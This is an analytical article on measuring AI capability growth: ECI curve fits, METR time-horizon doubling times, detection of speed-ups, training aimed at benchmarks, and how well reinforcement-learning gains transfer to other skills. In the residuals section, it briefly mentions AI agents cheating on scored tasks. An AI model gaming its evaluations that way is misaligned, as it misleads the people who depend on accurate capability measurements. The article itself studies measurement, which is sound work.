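The April 2026 study was broader than either of these analyses, covering four measures. Epoch AI examined the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. It also built two indices from results on individual questions, using a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI. One index combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the other used WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

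The study fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning models and for others | Can change once, along with a jump |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Can change once, without a jump |
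| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Grows without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

The time-horizon results are on a logarithmic scale, so a single straight line already means that the horizon is growing exponentially. An exponential curve on that scale means that the horizon is doubling increasingly fast.

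Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of models that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, then calculated the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of the predictions for later models. They then added the next model to the data used for fitting and repeated the procedure. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalises curves that bend to fit random scatter, because such curves usually forecast badly. The researchers calculated errors over several forecasting periods but chose six months as the main one. A longer period would have been a harder test, but there was too little data for it.

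Epoch AI also checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few AI models. For the versions of the data with one point per release, it removed each model in turn and ranked the curves again. For the daily versions, it removed one block at a time, each containing a tenth of the days. Any curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials was added to the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

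The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split did best across the three. It showed a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as among other models. But for any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. These curves can lead to different forecasts. The reasoning split predicts steady progress at the new pace, while an exponential curve predicts that the pace will keep rising.

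There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. The researchers already knew about reasoning models when they included the split, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known where to divide the data. The three measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate tests would be. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and a set of hard competition problems called MATH Level 5. Ho and colleagues also used these three benchmarks, among others, to build the original version of the ECI.

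On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. One possible reason is the test's restricted setting, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Another is that the record from before reasoning models is short, which makes the earlier slope hard to estimate. For example, if five models are spread evenly over one year and their scores scatter by 2 points around a rising line, the slope has a standard error of about 2.5 points a year, so a true pace of 8 points a year could easily look like 5 or 11. Spreading the same five models over two years would halve the standard error.

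The cross-validation was also less informative for WeirdML V2. Its first training window ended in January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so no round could test whether a trend fitted to data from before then would have failed afterwards. The first windows for the ECI and the time horizon ended early enough to test this.

Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics. WeirdML V2 doesn't settle this, since it is also an automatically scored programming test.

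### The doubling time of the time horizon

METR's original estimate, in Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. The paper also raised the possibility that it had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this.

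Most later estimates of the growth rate were higher. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which made progress in 2025 roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. Epoch AI, using its two-line method, found a 40% acceleration in METR's data, with a breakpoint in October 2024. After METR revised its tasks, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

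Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles the pace, close to the change in the ECI. But the estimates cover different periods, and METR changed the tasks between them, so the series does not by itself show continuous acceleration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the revised Time Horizon 1.1 follows the same method with a larger set of tasks. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which may account for part of the difference between the old and new doubling times.

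The most recent horizons are the least certain, and because they come at the end of the series, they strongly influence its slope. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress even at the faster pace. METR had few tasks of this length, and for many of them it had to guess how long people would need. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

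Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

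Another problem is that doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same gain in ability. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and the spline predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

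This affects the comparison of pace, because the best models were in the flat region during 2023 and most of 2024. In the METR data that Epoch AI published with its first estimate, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 30 minutes for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and about 290 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The horizon doubled every eight months in the first period and every four months in the second. If the doublings in the first period were also the easy ones, progress in actual difficulty sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially, and their result does not settle whether progress is general or narrow, since nearly all of these tasks involve software.

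### How soon a new speed-up would show

All of these analyses were done in hindsight. A speed-up is harder to recognise while it is happening, as the latest ECI record illustrates. Extending Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model from 164.5 to about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. Even if the trend had not changed, about one record in twenty would score at least that high. The comparison is also rough, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds scores, so a single model this far above the trend is at best suggestive of a speed-up.

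Ho and colleagues used a simulation to find out how much data a monitor would need to detect a change of pace. They simulated 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years. The models' true capability rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers calculated its scores from capability and difficulty using the formula that underlies the index. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which carry little information.

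They then estimated the true capabilities from the scores alone. A program fitted two lines to the record-setters and searched for the best breakpoint, much as Epoch AI did with the real index. If the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen factor, they counted the speed-up as detected.

With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the speed-up made little difference, and an eightfold speed-up was no easier to detect than a fourfold one.

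The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models did not speed up, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose 20 of 100 periods contain a real speed-up and the method detects 19 of them. At the average rate, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so fewer than two in five alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to decide when to investigate further.

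On the real data, their method found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. These slopes equal about 8 and 16 ECI points a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged an acceleration. A simpler check gave a similar result. The researchers extended the trend as of the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment for such a forecast. The forecast only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

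Detecting a change of pace within two to three months depends on favourable assumptions. The simulated benchmarks all follow the logistic curve that the method expects, and their difficulty rises on a steady schedule. The simulation also matches models to benchmarks at random, whereas developers and evaluators choose tests deliberately. It therefore leaves out the artefact that arises when new benchmarks favour the fastest-improving fields.

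Ho and colleagues also did not simulate narrow gains, such as models improving faster at coding while their other skills continue to improve at the old pace. In their limited scenario, only some models speed up, but those models improve on every benchmark at once because each has a single capability number. On the real index, models that sped up only in coding would score higher on the coding benchmarks, which would raise their estimated capability, and the method could detect an acceleration just as it could for general progress.

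## How training aimed at benchmarks can steepen the curve

A simple model shows how much a capability index can accelerate when only benchmarked skills improve faster, and what would have to happen to other skills at the same time. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but the index's starting and ending growth rates, 8 and 15 points a year, approximate the ECI's.

### Moving effort between two skills

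Suppose AI models have two equally important skills, and benchmarks test only the first. Developers add a total of 16 points a year, divided between the skills however they like. General progress is the average gain across the two, so it is always 8 points a year.

With an even split, both skills improve by 8 points a year, and so does the index, which measures only the first. If developers move to a split of 15 and 1, the index rises by 15 points a year while general progress stays at 8.

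To produce the reported speed-up in this way, developers would have to cut progress on the other skill from 8 points a year to 1. Evaluators can look for such a slowdown in tasks outside the benchmarks. There is weak early evidence against it, because progress did not visibly stall on WeirdML V2, the one measure where Epoch AI found no speed-up. A smaller speed-up would require a smaller slowdown. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up, the benchmarked skill would improve by 10.4 points a year and the other by 5.6.

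Reallocation can speed up the index only until all the effort goes to the benchmarked skill, when the index would rise by 16 points a year. Developers could keep up that pace for as long as they neglected the other skill, but they could not increase it by reallocation. Reallocation is therefore a poor explanation for a second speed-up. If the pace doubled again, as METR estimated it did at Anthropic in 2026, the index in this example would go from rising 15 points a year to rising 30, and moving the last of the effort would supply only 1 of the 15 extra points.

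### What moves the limit

Most indices include some skills that developers neglect. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI, including chess puzzles and a writing test alongside many tests of coding and mathematics. If the second skill makes up 20% of the index, the fastest possible rise from reallocation alone is 0.8 × 16, or 12.8 points a year. Reallocation alone could not then explain a rise of 15 points a year. The 20% is only an example, since the ECI has no fixed weights and its mix of benchmarks changes over time.

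The limit is much higher if benchmarked skills started with little of the effort. Suppose there are four equal skills, each improving by 8 points a year, and benchmarks test one of them. That skill starts with a quarter of the effort, so its pace could quadruple to 32 points a year if it received all the effort. It could reach 15 if the other three slowed to about 5.7, which would be much harder to notice than a near-halt.

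In general, if benchmarked skills start with a share q of the effort and speed up by a factor r, the other skills keep this fraction of their former pace:

(1 − qr)/(1 − q)

If benchmarked skills initially received a share q of the training effort, reallocating effort to them can speed up their progress by a factor of at most 1/q. Nobody outside the laboratories knows q. The fact that progress on other skills has not nearly stopped rules out reallocation as the sole cause only if q was already large.

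The example also assumes that twice the effort brings twice the progress. If progress instead grows with the square root of effort, putting everything into one of two skills raises its pace only from 8 to 11.3. General progress would fall from 8 to 5.7, because the second skill loses more than the first gains.

Transfer between skills also lowers the limit. Suppose every point that developers add directly to one skill also adds half a point to the other. If they split their work evenly, each skill's 8 points a year consist of 5.3 from direct work and 2.7 from transfer. Moving all the direct work to the benchmarked skill raises its pace only to 10.7 points a year, while the other skill still improves by 5.3 through transfer. Reallocation alone could raise the index's pace to 15 points a year only if less than 7% of each direct gain carried over to the other skill. If direct gains carried over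 in full, the split would not affect the index.

### When the same slope means general progress

Developers' total effort grows over time rather than staying fixed. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Developers can therefore put more work into benchmarked skills without reducing their other work. But budgets were also growing during the slower period, so doubling them does not imply that the pace of progress will double.

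The index in the table measures only the benchmarked skill. It rises by 8 points a year in the first row and by 15 in every other row.

| What changes | Benchmarked skill | Other skill | General progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Effort moves to the benchmarked skill | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Extra effort on the benchmarked skill, no transfer | 15 | 8 | 11.5 |
| Extra effort on the benchmarked skill, half transfers | 15 | 11.5 | 13.25 |
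| Extra effort on both skills | 15 | 15 | 15 |

An index slope of 15 can thus occur with no general acceleration or with a near-doubling of the general pace. The third row shows a narrow acceleration, but general progress speeds up by half as much as the index because the benchmarked skill makes up half of general progress. If it were one of four equally weighted skills, the 7 extra points would add only 1.75 to general progress without transfer, or about 4.4 if half of the gain carried over to each of the other three.

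### Why one score cannot show the split

In the last four rows of the table, models gain the same amount on the benchmarked skill each year. Their benchmark scores would therefore be the same, and any statistical method that uses only those scores must produce the same result for all four rows. A larger sample of models would not help, because the missing information is about the second skill.

Adding tests of the second skill helps only if analysts look at those results separately. If the second skill has a weight of 20% in the index, a 15-point gain in the first skill and a 1-point gain in the second raise the index by 12.2 points, the same as a 12.2-point gain in both.

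The correlations between benchmarks, which seem to be evidence of a single general ability, have the same weakness. Suppose each test score is the sum of two independent parts, one that reflects the developer's overall effort and one specific to that test. If both parts have the same variance across models, any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and the first principal component of ten tests explains 55% of the variance. Now suppose developers train all ten skills together, and the variance of the common part triples. The correlation rises to 0.75 and the first component's share to about 78%. The index looks more general, although improving one skill still doesn't improve the others.

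Krakauer traces this ambiguity to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that overlap in what tests sample can produce a general factor without a single underlying ability. Krakauer also notes that AI developers optimise for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. That gives some reason for caution about results such as the single factor that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats as strong evidence of a general capability.

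However, joint training doesn't fully explain the correlations. If developers had simply started training all the tested skills together more intensively, the first component's share should have risen when reasoning models arrived, but it fell in Krakauer's small sample.

Differences between developers are somewhat more informative. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI of Anthropic's models with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude did better on software than their general score implied and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap was under 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it may be closing. A developer's priorities can evidently affect particular skills, but a gap this small is also consistent with most of the gain being common to both fields.

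### What developers pay to train

Developers' spending is more direct evidence that they target particular skills. Much of it goes on environments, which are the simulated websites, programs or code collections in which a model practises. A task combines an environment with an instruction and a grader. For example, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

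Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Training on a task also has a computing cost, which one environment company estimates at about $2,400. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion.

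Coding and mathematics came first, but by the time of the interviews, demand was growing fastest for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder thought laboratories focused on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and a third person thought the market for them might be shrinking. These accounts suggest that developers are not simply putting more and more effort into the most heavily benchmarked skills.

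The purchases also differ between developers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that works with more than a dozen environment companies. OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, often for about $20,000 each, to train an agent that uses a browser. Coding environments are most in demand, and developers can make many of them automatically. One public method started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 that had a test the original code failed and the changed code passed. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source.

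Developers also pay for human expertise in fields where answers are harder to check. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from developers of AI models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

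These figures show that targeting is common and growing, but not that developers aim at benchmarks for their own sake. The ECI includes tests of bug-fixing, computer use and office tasks, which customers also want models to do. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that laboratories want models that do "economically valuable work". But 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, relays unconfirmed claims that some buyers purchase questions to climb leaderboards. Work done for either reason would raise the index, but work aimed at customers is more likely to improve skills that people need.

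The figures also don't show whether developers put less effort into other skills. Kourabi and Patel provide partial evidence of where the computing power went. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. Other developers had shifted much less computing power to these stages. Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, used only about 5% as much on them as on pretraining, and Google probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both still had plenty of room to shift resources, so the limit on reallocation may be some way off. But not all later-stage training targets benchmarks, and developers can also target skills during pretraining through their choice of data.

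### How far reinforcement learning carries over

Transfer is easier to study than budgets. Researchers can train a model by reinforcement learning on one kind of task and test it on other kinds before and after the training.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for a correct final answer.

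The paper measures transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, this ratio was 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions also helped with other reasoning, but made the model worse at tasks that need little reasoning, where the ratio was −41%.

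The two positive ratios depend heavily on one test each. Recalculating from the published scores reduces the 80% to about 15% without ACPBench, a planning test, and the 29% to about 5% without CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The model's ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model before any training, so the very low starting score probably had more to do with the test set-up than with planning ability.

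Cheng and colleagues also repeated the training, using 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The base model's scores on four mathematics tests rose by an average of 12 points. On 14 other tests, eight scores rose and six fell, and the median change was a gain of less than 2 points. Competitive programming scores rose from 21.0% to 23.6%, while tool use scores fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

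They then trained a second model on the same problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It gained only about 2 points in mathematics and got worse on 10 of the 14 other tests, but its tool use improved from 43.3% to 52.6%. The same training can therefore improve a skill it doesn't target in one model and worsen that skill in another.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from the first model before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model used three approaches, while the trained model used binary search every time. A preference like this helps on other tasks that suit the same strategy and hurts on tasks that need a strategy the model now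 avoids. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers.

Transfer looks much stronger in *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on just 5,000 prompts at a time. They trained some versions on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and others on open-ended conversation, with a second AI model scoring responses by what people tend to prefer.

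| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, almost exactly as much as conversation training did. It also improved conversation, but less than half as much as conversation training did. Yin and colleagues found that the gain on MATH500 came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, not tidier answers.

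Still, mathematics and casual conversation are unlikely to teach the same amount of programming. The equal gains more likely arose because a model already has abilities after pretraining that it uses unreliably, and almost any reinforcement learning helps to bring them out. Leading developers got that gain long ago, so we can infer little from it about what another year of training on mathematics would do for an advanced model.

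Transfer also depends on the skill being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six fields. Models improved considerably at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, which the paper attributes to the deep knowledge they already have of those three subjects. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly through practice on those tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles could help with mathematics, but training on a single set of puzzles often lowered coding scores.

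This pattern makes it harder to treat a capability index as a measure of general progress. Mathematics, code and science are the most heavily benchmarked fields, and they also seem to be the easiest to improve by training on other fields. A developer who trains on something else may therefore still raise the index, while gains in mathematics and code do less for skills that the index leaves out. The model above assumed equal transfer in both directions, so it may overstate how much gains on benchmarked tasks improve other skills.

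Some of the gain within mathematics may be narrower than it looks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained for mathematical reasoning. The trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 percentage points higher than the base model on average. This gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base model, a short round of reinforcement learning on the test's own questions. That training used one example with a known answer, then rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

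They conclude that much of the original gain was familiarity with the task. But their method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it could also have taught the base model some of the same skills. Either way, the lead was easy to reproduce. Models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, however, so not all training gains are this easy to reproduce.

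All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most trained them on one or two fields for a few hours or days. Leading developers train far larger models on many fields at once, which could produce more general habits. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* partly supports this, since training on an even mix of all six fields improved reasoning broadly, with little interference between fields. But a mixture also covers more of the test fields directly, so this result is not evidence that skills transfer to fields outside the mixture.

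How closely the index tracks general progress depends on how much of the gain on one skill carries over to others. In the four-skill version of the model, extra effort on the benchmarked skill raises the index's growth from 8 to 15 points a year. If 15% of that gain carries over to each of the other skills, as in Huan and colleagues' results without the planning test, general progress rises to about 10.5 points a year. At their published figure of 80%, it rises to about 14. Neither growth figure is an estimate of real progress, because the transfer percentages come from relative gains on a handful of tests, not from ECI points.

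## Looking inside the index for signs of a narrow gain or an artefact

A capability index reduces a large table of scores to one number per model, but the table also holds information about which skills improved and how the tests behaved. Ho and colleagues' method has a public implementation, so anyone can refit the ECI differently and see whether the 2024 speed-up still appears. Seven checks are useful for this.

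| Check | What to compute | Result that suggests a narrow gain or an artefact | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one domain | The index without, say, coding tests | The speed-up shrinks or disappears | Less data, which can hide a real speed-up |
| Keep the benchmarks fixed | The index from tests that old and new models both took | The speed-up shrinks or disappears | Old tests are too easy to register recent gains |
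| Examine the residuals | Actual minus predicted scores, by domain and release date | Newer models beat their predictions in targeted domains and fall short elsewhere | Better tools or test settings in those domains |
| Add a second dimension | Two numbers per model instead of one | The speed-up is mostly in the second number | The choice of axes, which the scores do not settle |
| Match old and new models | Score gaps between equally capable models on each benchmark | Newer models do better on particular benchmarks | Other differences between the two groups |
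| Track discrimination | Each benchmark's slope against its release date | Newer benchmarks have steeper slopes | Newer tests really do separate models better |
| Change the curve | The index with a different S-shaped curve | The size of the speed-up changes a lot | Too few scores near 0% and 100% to choose a curve |

These checks are better at showing that the speed-up depends on the choice of tests than at explaining why. For example, if the speed-up disappears when the coding benchmarks are removed, progress may have accelerated only in coding, or the index may have given coding too much weight.

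### Refitting the index

Suppose half of an index is coding benchmarks, and progress on them speeds up from 8 points a year to 22 while progress on the rest stays at 8. The full index then speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, but a version without the coding benchmarks keeps rising by 8. If both halves had sped up to 15, the version without coding would have sped up too.

Real data are less clear, because removing benchmarks also removes evidence. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis gives this as the reason for not refitting the ECI on only its earlier or later benchmarks. The data are already sparse, and the extra noise could hide a real change of pace. One check is to also remove random groups of benchmarks of the same size. If the speed-up remains after 95 of 100 random removals but disappears when the coding benchmarks are removed, the loss of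 data is unlikely to be why it disappeared. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would make such comparisons easy.

Using a fixed set of benchmarks prevents new tests from changing the mix of skills an index measures, but few benchmarks stay useful for long enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast the price of AI services has fallen. Only ten of those benchmarks had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still distinguished between the newer models. By August 2026, three of the ten were saturated, meaning at least half of the most capable 10% of models scored within 5 percentage points of the maximum.

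Epoch AI's WeirdML index is built from the individual questions of one benchmark, so it is a small, fixed set, and new tests cannot have hidden or created a speed-up in it. However, it covers only a short period before reasoning models. Another easy check is to compare archived versions of the ECI, which shows how much new benchmarks changed the earlier trend.

Changing the curve tests a different assumption. On the logistic curve, scores of 50%, 75% and 95% in successive years mean that progress sped up by about two thirds. On the normal curve, another standard choice in educational testing, the same scores mean it sped up by 44%.

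The normal and logistic curves differ mainly in their tails, where good data can show which fits better. Lewis notes that chess rating systems moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have too few informative scores near 0% and 100% for a similar test.

### Reading the residuals

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score its capability predicts. If the formula predicts 73% and the model scores 85%, the residual is +12 percentage points. If the acceleration is narrow, newer models should score above their predictions in coding and mathematics and below them elsewhere, by a wider margin than older models did.

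Small residuals don't rule out a narrow gain. Suppose models improve by 4 units in coding and by 1 unit in everything else. If half of the newer models' tests are coding tests, the best single estimate of the gain is 2.5 units. That is 1.5 units too low for coding and 1.5 too high for the rest, so the split is clear in the residuals. If 80% of the tests are coding tests, the estimate is 3.4 units, which is only 0.6 too low for coding. It is 2.4 units too high for the rest, but those are only a fifth of the tests. If evaluators give the newer models only coding tests, the split doesn't appear in the residuals at all.

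Residuals can also show whether a model fails mainly on the harder tasks. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) proposes a measure of this, called "generality", and applies it to game-playing systems. A general system solves nearly all the easy tasks and fails at the hard ones, while a specialised system may solve some hard tasks and fail at easy ones. In the paper's example, a calculator that fails only when numbers get too long is still general, but one that can multiply only even numbers is not.

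All such measures depend on which systems and tasks the analyst includes. If every model in the sample is strong at coding, coding tasks will look easy, and strength in coding won't look like specialisation.

An analyst with access to METR's task data tried to explain why four AI models succeeded more or less often on its software tasks than their time horizons predicted, leaving out the shortest tasks. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus). Another model, GPT-5.4, explored each task and graded it on about 25 yes-or-no features, including whether the task was close to what developers probably train on and whether an AI agent could check its own score with little effort.

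If developers target familiar, checkable work, models should do better than predicted on such tasks. The first results showed little sign of this. The analyst had named three task features in advance as the most promising, and all three had small effects with wide error margins, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the other features, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on just one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew.

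The result is weak evidence against a narrow gain. The tasks all involve software and can be scored by a program, so they vary less in how checkable they are than work in general does. The human completion times behind the predictions are noisy, GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some features, and a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved. The analyst still believes that AI agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, but now thinks the difference is harder to describe with simple properties.

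The analysis averages four recent models, which is its main limitation for the question of pace. If the acceleration is narrow, models' advantage on familiar, checkable tasks should have *grown* after 2024. Testing this would require the same residuals for models from 2023 and early 2024.

### Adding a second dimension

An analyst who finds a pattern in the residuals can give each model a second number to represent it. The formula becomes

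score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b) + β_b S_m)

Here S_m is the model's specialism, such as extra strength in coding, and β_b is how much it raises the score on benchmark b. If the 2024 speed-up appears in S but not in C, the gain looks narrow.

But the scores do not determine which direction counts as general. Suppose coding scores had been rising by 8 points a year and now rise by 15, while scores for other skills still rise by 8. One analyst might define general capability as the average of the two, which now rises by 11.5 points a year. Another might define it as performance on the other tests, which still rises by 8, and treat the extra coding progress as specific to coding. Both definitions fit the scores equally well, but general capability has sped up only under the first.

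The data may also be too sparse to reveal further factors. This is true of the residuals on Zhu's scale, because different benchmarks cover very different sets of models. The attempt to fit four skill axes to the ECI had scores for only 6% of possible model-benchmark pairs, and it needed extra assumptions to settle on one answer, including that later releases in a model family tend to be better.

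There are still signs that a single score does not fully capture models' ability. Zhu also used results on individual questions to estimate ability separately within each of five benchmarks. The median rank correlation between these estimates and the overall scale was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

### Comparing equally capable old and new models

Schools face a similar problem when they compare pupils from different years. Educational testers want *measurement invariance*, which means that pupils of equal ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whatever group they belong to. An item that violates this shows *differential item functioning*. One cause is *item drift*, where an item becomes easier over the years because pupils have seen it or schools now teach the topic.

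A standard test uses this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × ability + c × group

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For AI models, the group could be 0 for those released before 2024 and 1 for later ones. Then c is the difference in log-odds between new and old models of equal capability, and it is zero if they do equally well. If older models at some level of capability score 50% on a benchmark and newer ones score 65%, c is about 0.6, and the newer models do better on the benchmark than their capability estimates explain. Testers remove items that show such a difference, estimate ability again from the rest and repeat the check.

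The method compares each test with the others, so it misses changes that affect all of them. If every benchmark became easier for newer models by the same amount, their estimated capability would rise. The method also doesn't identify which tests are misleading. If newer models do better than expected on coding and worse than expected on general knowledge, the equation doesn't show whether the coding tests exaggerate their ability or the knowledge tests understate it.

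As Lewis points out, the closest parallel to the ECI in education is *vertical scaling*, which puts tests for different school years on one scale. Pupils in neighbouring years answer some of the same items, and testers use those items to link the tests. Suppose most of the shared items are about fractions, which pupils learn in the fourth year. Fourth-year pupils will do far better on them than third-year pupils, and the scale will overstate how much pupils learn that year in mathematics as a whole.

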